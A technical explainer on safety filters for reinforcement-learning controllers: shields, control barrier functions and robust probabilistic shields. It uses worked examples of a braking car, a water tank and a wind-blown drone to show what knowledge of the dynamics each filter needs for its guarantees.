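# What Shields, Control Barrier Functions and Safety Layers Must Know About a System's Dynamics

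## Why does a safety filter need to know the dynamics?

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It checks each command before the machine carries it out and changes any that would lead to harm. Engineers fit these filters to robots, drones and self-driving cars, often because the controller is a neural network that learned by trial and error and nobody can prove much about its behavior. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviews the field and divides the work of every filter into monitoring, which rates the proposed command, and intervention, which adjusts or overrides it.

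A safety filter judges a command before it takes effect, so it has to predict what the command will do. Every filter therefore contains a model, explicit or implicit, of how the system responds. The main designs differ in how detailed this model must be, and their safety proofs are only as reliable as the model.

### Agent, dynamics and constraint

Most work on learning controllers starts from the Markov decision process (MDP). The controller, called the agent, observes the system's state and picks an action. The state is a list of numbers that is enough to predict what comes next. The system then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects a lot of reward over time.

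The dynamics are the rule by which a state and an action produce the next state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a deterministic version, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ). In the random version, a function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the random version with a delivery drone on a grid. In one cell, the command "north" moves the drone north with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it north-east into a building. Whether "north" is dangerous in a given cell depends on the wind and the buildings, so a filter without a model of the wind can't judge whether the command is safe there.

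*State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to write safety as a constraint. A constrained MDP attaches a cost to each transition and caps the expected sum of costs over a run. A state-wise constraint caps the cost of every transition, so C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w for all t. In the paper's example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A policy that drops one glass in a thousand may well satisfy a cap on the expected sum, but it violates the state-wise constraint, because later safe transitions can't make up for a drop.

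A safety filter enforces state-wise constraints by checking the agent's proposed action at every time step. It predicts where the action would lead and tests that prediction. If the action passes, the filter sends it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes a different action. This procedure is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the test.

### A car and a wall

A car at distance d from a wall is driving towards it at speed v, and its brakes can decelerate it at no more than b. The car must never let d fall below zero. Under full braking it needs v/b seconds to stop and covers v/2 metres per second on average, so it travels v²/(2b) metres. It can stop in time only if d ≥ v²/(2b). At v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and b = 8 m/s², it needs 25 m to stop.

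Now suppose the car is 20 m from the wall at the same speed. It has not broken the constraint, and in the next 0.1 s it will cover only about 2 m, so a filter that tests only whether the next state breaks the constraint will pass the action. Even if the car brakes as hard as it can from this moment, the filter will pass thirteen actions in a row and reject the fourteenth. By then the car is 0.76 m from the wall, moving at 9.6 m/s, and would need 5.76 m to stop.

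The safe set contains the states that satisfy the constraint now, which here means d ≥ 0. A control invariant set is a set of states from which some allowed action always keeps the system inside the set. The states with d ≥ v²/(2b) form such a set because, under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance v²/(2b) both shrink at rate v, so the margin between them stays constant until the car stops. No allowed action stops the car in a shorter distance, so this is the largest control invariant set inside the safe set.

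Papers use different terms to distinguish states that satisfy the constraint now from states where future violations can also be prevented. Hsu and colleagues call the states that satisfy the constraint the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for a control invariant set that contains no failures. In their example, a drone that has not yet hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it is in the constraint set but not the safe set. Könighofer and colleagues call a crash state "unsafe" and a state from which the environment can force a crash "dangerous". Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, use "safe set" for the constraint alone, as this report does, and warn that a state can satisfy a geometric constraint even when no input can prevent a later violation. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this distinction as the fundamental problem of safety-critical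 control.

A safety filter needs to know the dynamics to determine whether the car can still stop before the wall. The condition d ≥ 0, where d is the distance to the wall, requires no knowledge of the car, but the condition d ≥ v²/(2b) depends on the braking deceleration b, which is part of the dynamics. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. A filter that assumes b = 8 m/s² will let the car get within 25 m before commanding full braking, and the car will hit the wall at 10 m/s.

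With the right b, the filter checks whether the next state stays in the control invariant set. Suppose the car is 26 m away at 20 m/s and the agent proposes to coast. After 0.1 s of coasting, the car would be 24 m away at the same speed and would need 25 m to stop, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes. After 0.1 s of full braking, the car is 24.04 m away at 19.2 m/s and needs 23.04 m to stop, which preserves the 1 m margin it started with.

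Finding some control invariant set is usually easy, but finding a large one is harder. For example, the parked states of a car form a control invariant set, since a parked car can stay parked, but a filter built on that set would never let the car move. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) lists the main methods for finding larger sets. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes the largest set directly, but it scales badly, and Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about six continuous state variables. Control barrier functions encode a set through a function of the state, and that set may be smaller than the largest one. Predictive filters define a set implicitly by solving a planning problem at each step. All three methods use a model of the dynamics.

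### Why one step ahead is too short

A safety filter can need to know the dynamics even when the system, unlike the car, has no momentum. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives a smaller example with no physics in it. The paper was motivated by the cooling of Google's data centres, where an agent has to experiment with fans and water flow while keeping the air temperature under a limit. Its model is linear. The next state is **A**x + **B**u plus noise, which the example leaves out.

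The state has two components. At each step, the new first component is half the old first component plus the old second component, and the new second component is whatever the agent chose. The first component must not exceed 1. The system starts at (1/2, 0) and the agent chooses 1. The next state is (1/4, 1), which is under the limit, so the action is one-step safe. On the following step the first component becomes 1/8 + 1 = 9/8, which is over the limit. The agent's second choice cannot change this, because a choice takes two steps to affect the first component.

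The test in this example fails because it stops one step too early, even though the agent has the exact matrices, there is no noise, and the system decays towards zero when left alone. Computing the control invariant set fixes this by adding aלא second constraint. The agent must keep the first component at or below 1, and must also keep half the first component plus the second at or below 1. From the starting state, these constraints permit any choice up to 7/8. The agent's choice of 1 exceeds this bound by 1/8, exactly the amount by which the system later exceeds its limit.

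This kind of filter therefore needs a correct model, but that is not enough. The designer also has to use the model to predict far enough ahead, or to compute in advance a set of states from which the system can be kept safe.

### The first action

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, shows why no algorithm can guarantee safety if the agent starts with no knowledge of the dynamics, no data and no trusted backup. In one environment, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a trap, a state that the agent can never leave and that gives no reward. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. Before its first action the agent has seen the same thing in both environments, so a deterministic agent picks the same action in both and enters the trap in one of them. Randomising does not help much, because an agent that picks *b*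 with probability q enters the trap on its first step with probability q in the first environment and 1 − q in the second, and at least one of these probabilities is a half or more.

Suppose the car's two pedals are unlabelled and it starts exactly 25 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Only full braking keeps it in the control invariant set. Pressing the wrong pedal takes it out, and so does pressing neither, because after 0.1 s of coasting the car is 23 m from the wall and still needs 25 m to stop.

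An agent can begin safely with small, tentative actions if small actions have small, reversible effects, but that is a fact about the dynamics that somebody has to know. The argument is also about the worst case. An agent that does not know the dynamics may stay safe, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the known ways to learn when errors can be irreversible into three groups: assume that the agent can recover from every error, give it prior knowledge, or let it ask for help. The first assumption fails when the agent can crash into a wall. The prior knowledge can be modest. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014), the agent starts from a mediocre but safe baseline policy, adds a little random noise to its actions,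 and returns to the baseline whenever the state is too far from any it has met before. Lu and colleagues assume a single "nominal safe action", such as running the fans and the water flow very high, which is expensive but keeps the air cool. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), the agent may abstain for a safe reward of zero. In that setting, an algorithm that always acts on the first round, whatever it observes, can have an infinite expected loss relative to the best policy.

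These backups still depend on some knowledge of the dynamics. "Full fans keep the air below the limit" describes how the system responds to an action. It is a small enough piece of the dynamics for an operator to vouch for from experience, and it is the piece that the first step requires.

Relying on outside help also requires assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls the problem "hopeless" for an agent that can learn only by trying actions. It then proves that, without further assumptions, even an agent with a mentor will in the worst case either keep asking for help at an undiminished rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The paper also gives an algorithm that asks less often over time, provided that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense and that what is safe in one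 situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Using previously recorded data requires assumptions too, because a measurement at one state constrains the dynamics at another only if something, such as smoothness, connects them.

### Four kinds of knowledge, one form of guarantee

The filters in common use rely on four kinds of knowledge about the dynamics. A shield uses a finite abstraction. For the car, the designer divides distance and speed into cells and records every cell the car might reach next from each cell under each pedal setting. A safety layer uses a one-step cost model learned from data, such as a fitted formula for how the pedal changes the distance to the wall one step later. A standard control barrier function uses an exact model, including the true value of b. Robust, input-to-state safe and Gaussian-process versions of the barrier condition use a model and a bound on its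 error, for instance that b lies between 6 and 8. Zhao and colleagues list these assumptions in a separate column of their literature table, with entries such as "linear cost functions" and "white-box system dynamics".

Every guarantee for these filters has the form "if assumption A holds, then the system satisfies the constraint, either always or with at least a stated probability 1 − δ". Hsu and colleagues respond to critics who accuse the field of promising absolute safety by explaining that a proof establishes conditions under which a particular kind of failure will not happen. Könighofer and colleagues write that the guarantees of shields are "always relative to the world model".

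The designer chooses how strong to make A, and a weaker assumption holds in more conditions but makes the filter more restrictive. If the designer assumes only that the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s², the guarantee still holds on a wet road, but at 20 m/s the car must keep 33.3 m from the wall even on a dry one. If the designer assumes only 4 m/s², the distance grows to 50 m. Hsu and colleagues note the extreme case, a model in which the next state can be anything, which is always true but lets no action pass any safety test.

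In a probabilistic guarantee, the probability δ covers failures that occur even though A holds, such as a rare gust from a wind distribution that the model describes correctly. It does not cover the chance that the distribution itself is wrong. It also matters whether δ applies to one step or to a whole run. If each 0.1 s step is safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the car gets through 100 seconds safely with a probability of only about 0.37. To be safe with probability 0.99 over those thousand steps, Lu and colleagues would require a failure probability of at most one in 100,000 at each step, a cautious figure that holds however the failures depend on each other. If the risk at each step never drops below some fixed positive level, failure becomes certain in a run that never ends, which is why Könighofer and colleagues usually state probabilistic guarantees for a finite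 number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

The full guarantee for the car is that if the brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² whenever the filter triggers them, and the car starts with d ≥ v²/16, then d never falls below zero. This is still true on an icy road, but the brakes there do not deliver 8 m/s², so it implies nothing about where the car will stop.

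## What must a shield's finite model get right?

A shield is a safety filter that an engineer computes before the agent takes its first action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents from work on reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to outside inputs. The engineer supplies a specification of what must never happen and a finite model of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm uses them to compute a table of allowed actions. The model has to include everything that can happen next, but for an absolute guarantee it doesn't need the likelihood of each outcome or the reward.

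### From a specification to a table of allowed actions

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, the agent sets the inlet valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent tries to save heating energy within these rules, but nobody knows in advance how that energy depends on the water level.

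The engineer first writes the specification as an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as events occur. Six states are enough here because the automaton only tracks whether the valve is open or closed and whether one, two, or at least three seconds have passed since it last switched. Switching too early, or a level outside the permitted range, sends the automaton to an error state that it never leaves.

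The second ingredient is the abstraction, which has one state for each whole litre from 0 to 99. Its only physics is the range of net flow for each valve position. With the valve closed, the net flow is between −1 and 0 litres per second, so the level stays the same or drops by one. With the valve open, the net flow is between 0 and 2, so the level stays the same or rises by one or two. Level 0 counts as a failure because it includes an empty tank.

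Pairing every water level with every valve state gives 600 combinations. Two extra states, one for errors and one for behavior outside the abstraction, bring the total to 602. The algorithm treats these states as positions in a two-player game. The environment picks the next water level from those the abstraction permits, and the system picks the valve setting. The system wins if play never reaches the error state. The game treats the water's users as an opponent trying to empty the tank or make it overflow, so a winning strategy works however they behave.

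Könighofer and colleagues describe how the algorithm solves the game. It starts with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly adds every state in which the environment can answer each of the system's actions with a move into the set. It stops when no more states can be added, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. The states outside this set form the winning region, which is a control invariant set of the finite model.

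Suppose the level is 3 and the valve has been open long enough to close. If it closes, it must stay closed for three seconds, and in that time the level can fall by one litre a second to 0. From level 4, the worst case ends at 1, where the valve can open again, and the level cannot fall while the valve is open. The valve may therefore close only at level 4 or above. An open valve can add 6 litres in three seconds, so opening it at 93 is safe, but opening it at 94 could overflow the tank.

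The shield allows an action in a state if every possible response by the environment keeps the game in the winning region. It can give the agent the list of allowed actions before each choice (a pre-shield), or it can let the agent choose and then replace any action that is not on the list (a post-shield). *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) derives both from the most permissive winning strategy. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

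### Every real transition needs a counterpart

The guarantee requires only that whenever the real system can go from state s to state s′ under action a, the abstraction contains a transition under a from the abstract state of s to the abstract state of s′. The system starts in the winning region, which contains no failures. In the abstraction, an allowed action leads only to winning states. By the condition above, the real next state corresponds to one of them, so the system stays in the winning region. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never reaches a failure.

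If the users draw 2 litres per second instead of at most 1, the shield fails in a certified state: level 4 with the valve open for at least three seconds, where the shield allows the agent to close the valve. If the tank holds 4.5 litres when the agent closes the valve, it holds 2.5 one second later. This is a drop from level 4 to level 2, a transition that the abstraction does not contain. If the valve stays closed, the tank holds 0.5 litres after another second and is empty before the three seconds are up. If the agent reopens the valve early, it breaks the rule about wear. Either way, the agent violates the specification after taking an action that the shield allowed.

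When the observed behavior departs from the abstraction, the game moves to the 602nd state, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state because it counts as a win for the system whatever happens next. They reason that a shield has to work only in environments that conform to the abstraction. But a shield built exactly this way stops restricting the agent after the first unmodelled step. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the specification cannot fail before the abstraction has. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing, or allowing only the safest available action.

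An engineer who is unsure about the outflow can add transitions to the abstraction. If the specification only lists things to avoid, this never makes the shield unsound, because it only gives the opponent more moves. It does make the shield more restrictive, and it can rule out a shield altogether. If the outflow can reach 2 litres per second while an open valve may deliver only 1, the opponent can drain the tank from any level even if the valve stays open, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists. If the engineer can also guarantee an inflow of 2 litres per second, a shield exists again, but the lowest level at which the valve may be closed rises from 4 to 7.

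For systems with continuous states, the usual abstraction is a grid. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields automatically from such a grid. Cell C has a transition to cell C′ under action a if at least one state in C can reach at least one state in C′ under that action. The paper states a theorem that a shield for this grid is also a shield for the continuous system.

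The rule is safe, but a badly chosen grid can make it useless. The car from earlier brakes at 8 m/s², so it loses 0.8 m/s in each 0.1 s step. If the speed cells are 1 m/s wide, a car that brakes from 20.9 to 20.1 m/s stays in the same cell, so the grid must include a transition in which full braking leaves the speed cell unchanged. The grid does not record where in the cell the car was, so the opponent can choose that transition repeatedly until the car hits the wall. The winning region therefore contains no moving car, at any distance. With speed cells 0.4 m/s wide, distance cells 0.1 m wide and a separate cell for a parked car, each braking step lowers the speed by about two cells and the shield works. At 20 m/s it requires about 27 m, compared with 25 m in the exact calculation. The extra 2 m comes from grid transitions that the real car cannot make.

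Listing the transitions is harder than solving the game. Brorholt and colleagues point out that for the general systems their tool accepts, no algorithm can always decide which cells are reachable from which. Their tool instead runs simulations from sample points in each cell, which can miss transitions. The model must also specify what happens when the system leaves the grid. In their example, a player hits a ball to keep it bouncing, and the ball can move faster than the grid covers. The user can declare that leaving the grid is always safe or always unsafe. If the user chooses sampling instead, the tool finds unsafe states outside the grid, and the resulting shield forbids hitting a ball that is already too fast.

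### What the model may leave out

The tank's abstraction omits the heater, and therefore the agent's entire reward, along with the water's temperature and the actual pattern of demand. None of these affects which water levels can follow a given level. The agent can learn about them by trial and error because the shield keeps the trials safe.

Leaving out the reward can make a model much smaller. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, shielded an agent that plays Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Each dot is either present or eaten, so every dot doubles the number of states, and a full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰. The dots don't affect whether a ghost can catch the player, so the shield's model can omit them, which reduces it to about 10¹² states.

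Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a simulated car as it learned to drive around a block. The shield received only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by 7.5 degrees, which gave it a turning radius of about 23 pixels, so 60 pixels left ample room to steer away. The shielded car never crashed during training. In the submarine game Seaquest, their shield tracked depth, oxygen and the number of rescued divers, and enforced two rules about when to surface. Neither rule involves the enemy submarines, so the model could leave them out and the shield gave no protection against them.

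Engineers may not be able to tell whether a variable is irrelevant to safety. An abstraction that drops a variable is still sound if it keeps every transition that is possible for any of the variable's values. It may be unsound if it silently fixes the variable at one value. *Uppaal Coshy* does this, setting each omitted variable to its value in the initial state, and Brorholt and colleagues warn that a careless omission can produce an unsound shield. In their bouncing-ball example, they omit a cost counter, which has no effect on the ball, and a clock that is always zero when the player acts. An engineer might omit the weight of a delivery van's cargo as a detail of the task, and a shield computed for an empty van would then lack the transitions of a loaded one, which takes longer to stop.

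The model must also map each real state to the correct abstract state. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

### Adding probabilities

A game-based shield treats likely and unlikely events alike. In the drone example of Könighofer and colleagues, a cell from which the wind might push the drone into a building counts as equally dangerous whether the wind does so four times in ten or once in a million. The safety proof therefore holds even if the engineer is badly wrong about the odds. But many systems have no winning region at all once every conceivable sensor failure is a possible move. A probabilistic shield instead accepts a small risk, so it needs to know the probabilities of these events.

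Jansen and colleagues compute the risk of each action, defined as the probability of a violation within the next ten steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows an action a if δ · risk(a) ≤ risk(safest action), where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The rule always allows at least one action, but it does not cap the risk. If the safest action has a risk of 40 percent, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 80 percent.

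They chose a finite horizon partly because the model only approximates the real system, and its errors accumulate as the horizon grows. But a short horizon limits the dangers a shield can prevent. In a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose only from 1 to 7 percent, and with four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the agent from being surrounded.

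A shield can also approve each action as safe enough and still let the whole run exceed the risk limit. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step task. At each step, action A carries no risk and action B fails with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 0.1, so the agent can choose B at most once. But a shield that assumes safe behavior from the next step onwards will approve B every time, because B followed only by A has a risk of exactly 0.1. An agent that picks B at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

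Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, close this gap by adding a risk budget q to the state. The run starts with q = p, the total risk that the designer accepts. Whenever the agent acts, it also assigns a budget α(s′) to each possible next state s′, subject to two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by their probabilities, must not exceed the current one: Σ P(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q.
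- No state may receive less than β(s′), an upper bound on the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′.

An unsafe state has β = 1, so it always uses up a budget of 1. Since the average budget never rises, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state cannot exceed p. In the four-step task with p = 0.1, choosing B at the first step requires 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × α ≤ 0.1, so α must be 0 for the safe outcome and only A is available from then on. With p = 0.19, the agent could choose B twice, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

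The theorem covers every policy an agent can follow inside the shield, so the bound holds during both training and deployment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy inside the shield comes close to the best of all safe policies as β approaches the true minimum risk, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below p. Standard value iteration, which computes such probabilities by repeated updating, approaches the true risk from below, and a β that is too low would invalidate the proof. The researchers therefore use a variant called interval iteration, which produces an upper bound. In their experiments, which included grid worlds, a data buffer and a Pac-Man maze, the shielded agent stayed within its bound throughout.

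All of this assumes that P is correct for everything that affects safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call this assumption strong and note that most work on shielding shares it. If B really fails with probability 0.2, an agent that uses its whole budget of 0.1 on one use of B runs twice the accepted risk. If A, which the model treats as harmless, really fails with probability 0.001 per step, the shield will allow A indefinitely, and the agent will have about a 63 percent chance of failing within a thousand steps. The second error is much smaller, but because the model is missing the transition to failure, the shield never counts that risk against the budget. Designers often have to estimate P from data, and Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that shields built on single best estimates can violate their bounds.

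### When the shield cannot observe the whole state

The shields described so far have access to the system's exact state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) drops this assumption. Its shield tracks the belief support, which is the set of all states the system could be in, given the actions and observations so far. After each action, the shield computes which states could follow from those in the set and removes any that contradict the new observation. It allows an action only if every belief support that could result is winning, meaning that some way of acting from there is safe for all the states in it.

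Suppose the car's distance sensor can be off by 2 m in either direction. After the first reading, the shield has to add 2 m to the stopping distance. Later readings can shorten the list of possible distances, because the shield can rule out any that the car could not have reached from the distances that were possible earlier.

Updating the list requires no probabilities, only the knowledge of which transitions and observations are possible. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield for avoiding bad states carries over from the model to the real system if every transition with positive probability in reality also has positive probability in the model. This is the soundness condition of the tank again. (One sentence in the paper states it the wrong way round, but the formal definition is clear.)

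A shield needs a more accurate model when the specification also requires the agent to reach a goal eventually. The model must then contain every real transition and no others. A transition that exists only in the model could make a dead end look like a route to the goal, and the shield would let the agent enter it. Extra transitions are harmless to the guarantee only when the specification is purely about avoidance.

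Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six simulated grid tasks. A standard learning algorithm violated the specification in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without the shield, and in none with it. The partial models matched the simulators, so this result confirms the theorem and the code but cannot show how often an engineer would get such a model right for a real machine.

The main difficulty with partial observability is computational. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible belief supports, which is more than a million for 20 states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) identifies this exponential growth as a limitation of the approach and splits the shield into smaller ones, each handling only belief supports of limited size.

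## Can a shield be built from sampled transitions?

A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate them by trying each action many times and counting the outcomes. The observed frequencies will differ somewhat from the true probabilities. The designer can ignore the difference and treat the frequencies as exact, or put an interval around each estimate and build a shield that is safe for every value inside. The interval method needs more data and blocks more actions, but its safety can be proved. The designer still has to supply information that samples can't provide, either which transitions are possible or how rare a possible transition can be.

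### A hundred flights without a crash

Suppose a delivery drone flies north from one cell of its map 100 times. It reaches open air 88 times, the wind pushes it to the edge of a building 12 times, and it never crashes. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of probabilities that makes these counts most likely, equals the observed frequencies of 0.88, 0.12 and 0. A shield computed from these probabilities treats an immediate crash as impossible.

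An estimate of zero crash risk based on 100 crash-free flights could easily be wrong. If the true crash probability is 1 percent, 100 flights in a row will pass without a crash 37 percent of the time. The shield would then allow the flight as if it had no risk of an immediate crash, and the drone would have a nearly 40 percent chance of crashing over the next 50 flights.

The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of probabilities that are reasonably compatible with a count. For k crashes in N flights, the upper limit is the crash probability at which k or fewer crashes would occur with probability τ/2. The lower limit is the one at which k or more would occur with probability τ/2. Whatever the true probability is, an interval computed this way contains it with probability at least 1 − τ. The general formulas use quantiles of the beta distribution:

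- lower limit = Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0
- upper limit = Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k), or 1 if k = N

If none of the N flights crashes, the upper limit U on the crash probability solves (1 − U)ᴺ = τ/2, so U = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N). For N = 100 and τ = 0.05, U is about 3.6 percent. A drone that crashes with that probability on each flight has an 84 percent chance of crashing at least once in 50 flights. The same calculation gives 17 percent for 1,000 crash-free flights and 1.8 percent for 10,000.

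All of a shield's intervals must be right at once. If there are ψ unknown transitions, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value is at most ψτ, so a designer who wants 95 percent confidence overall has to set τ = 0.05/ψ. In a gridworld with 225 cells and five actions, up to 225² × 5 = 253,125 transitions are possible, and τ is then about 2 in 10 million. The upper limit after 100 crash-free flights rises from 3.6 to 14.9 percent. This increase is modest for so many simultaneous guarantees because the limit depends on τ only through its logarithm.

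The number of flights needed also depends on the choice of confidence interval. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin of √(ln(2/τ)/2N) on each side of the estimate, regardless of how rare the event is. For 0 events in 100 flights, with τ = 0.05, that margin is 13.6 percent. Reducing it to the Clopper–Pearson limit of 3.6 percent would take about 1,400 flights. Galesloot and colleagues chose the inequality for its simplicity and note that tighter intervals exist.

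### Planning against the worst case

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, extends the risk-budget shield of the previous section from exact probabilities to intervals. For each state s and action a, the set 𝒫(s, a) contains every probability distribution over next states that lies within the intervals. An MDP with these sets instead of single distributions is called a robust MDP. It works like a game in which the agent picks an action, and an adversary then picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent.

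As before, the shield needs an upper bound β(s) on the lowest achievable risk from state s. The robust Bellman operator ℬ computes this risk one step at a time:

- (ℬβ)(s) = 1 if s is unsafe
- (ℬβ)(s) = minₐ max_{μ ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ μ(s′) β(s′) otherwise

In the drone example, let β be 1 for a crash, 0.2 at the edge of the building and 0 in open air. With τ = 0.05 for each interval, the crash probability lies between 0 and 0.036, the edge probability between 0.064 and 0.200, and the open-air probability between 0.800 and 0.936. The adversary gives the crash its maximum of 0.036 and open air its minimum of 0.800. The probabilities must sum to 1, so 0.164 remains for the edge. The worst-case risk of flying north is therefore 0.036 + 0.164 × 0.2, or 6.9 percent. The risk calculated from the observed frequencies is 0.12 × 0.2, or 2.4 percent.

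The shield can use any β for which ℬβ ≤ β in every state. If the agent always takes the minimising action, the expected value of β never rises, whatever the adversary does. Since β equals 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching such a state from s is at most β(s).

The violation budget then works as it did with known probabilities, except that the worst-case average replaces the ordinary one. If the current budget is y, the shield accepts an assignment of new budgets v(s′) only if

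max_{μ ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ μ(s′) v(s′) ≤ y.

If the agent randomises between actions, the average of these worst cases must stay within y. Suppose the drone has a budget of 0.1. The crash uses 0.036 and the edge uses 0.033, which leaves enough for a budget of 0.039 in open air for the rest of the run. With the observed frequencies, that budget would be 0.086. The drone can therefore take less risk later in the run, purely because the designer has only 100 samples.

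The soundness theorem holds because the average under any distribution in 𝒫(s, a) can't exceed the worst-case average. If the true distribution belongs to this set, the expected budget never rises on the real system either. As with known probabilities, this keeps the risk of the whole run at or below p, even if the designer doesn't know the true distribution.

The theorem assumes that every interval contains its true probability, which happens with probability at least 1 − ψτ. If ψτ is 0.05, the risk in each run is at most p with 95 percent confidence. The remaining 5 percent covers misleading samples. Because all runs share the same shield, misleading samples may make the bound wrong for every run, and repeating the task does not average the error out.

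Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a converse. If β is the smallest valid bound and abstract histories determine the real ones, the shield loses no reward compared with any policy that is safe for every distribution in the sets. Galesloot and colleagues give a weaker guarantee. Their shield allows an action if the worst-case risk from the current state onwards is below a threshold θ, and they prove that, with high confidence, the true risk is also below θ. The shield ignores risks the agent has already taken, so the total over a run can exceed θ, as in the four-step task of the previous section.

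### How the two kinds of shield performed

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shields in three simulated environments, each with two variants. In the first, an agent keeps a data buffer from running empty while limiting its use of a fast setting. In the second, the agent crosses a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, and one move in ten slips. The third is a Pac-Man maze with a ghost. The required probability of satisfying the specification ranged from 0.5 to 0.99 across the variants. The researchers drew 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, set the overall confidence to 95 percent, and trained with three random seeds.

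The maximum-likelihood shield often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, although its agents frequently earned high rewards. The robust shield met the level whenever the researchers could build it, but with the fewest samples they sometimes could not. In the Pac-Man variant with slippery moves, for example, the intervals were so wide that the worst-case risk at the start exceeded p. With more samples, the robust shield blocked fewer actions, and its agents' rewards approached those earned under a shield computed from the exact probabilities.

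These results are better evidence against maximum likelihood than for the robust shield. The researchers estimated safety from 15 evaluation episodes per seed, or 45 in total. Even if all 45 were safe, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the risk would be 7.9 percent, which is too high to confirm the 5 percent limit in the ordinary Pac-Man maze, let alone the 1 percent limit in one of the grid tasks. The case for the robust shield therefore rests mainly on the theorem, whose guarantee holds only if its assumptions do.

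### The transition nobody has seen

The drone's record contains no motor failure. If motors fail once in ten million flights, even a record of 100,000 flights has a 99 percent chance of containing no failure. For any N, the chance that N samples all miss an event of probability ε is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. No finite record can therefore rule out an event it doesn't contain. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the probability of an unseen event shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N but never reaches zero.

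In a run with no fixed end, even a very small upper limit rules out any shield. If the designer doesn't know which transitions exist, the adversary may give every action in every state a small chance of leading straight to an unsafe state. This chance recurs at every step, so failure eventually becomes certain. The bound β is then 1 everywhere, and no shield can meet any p below 1.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider two ways for the designer to supply the information that the data cannot provide. The designer may know the transition graph, which lists every transition with positive probability, so any transition not on the list has a probability of exactly zero. Or the designer may know a number p_min such that every transition that exists has at least that probability. If the lower limits on the probabilities of the outcomes already seen add up to more than 1 − p_min, any other outcome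 would have a probability below p_min, so the designer can rule it out at the chosen confidence.

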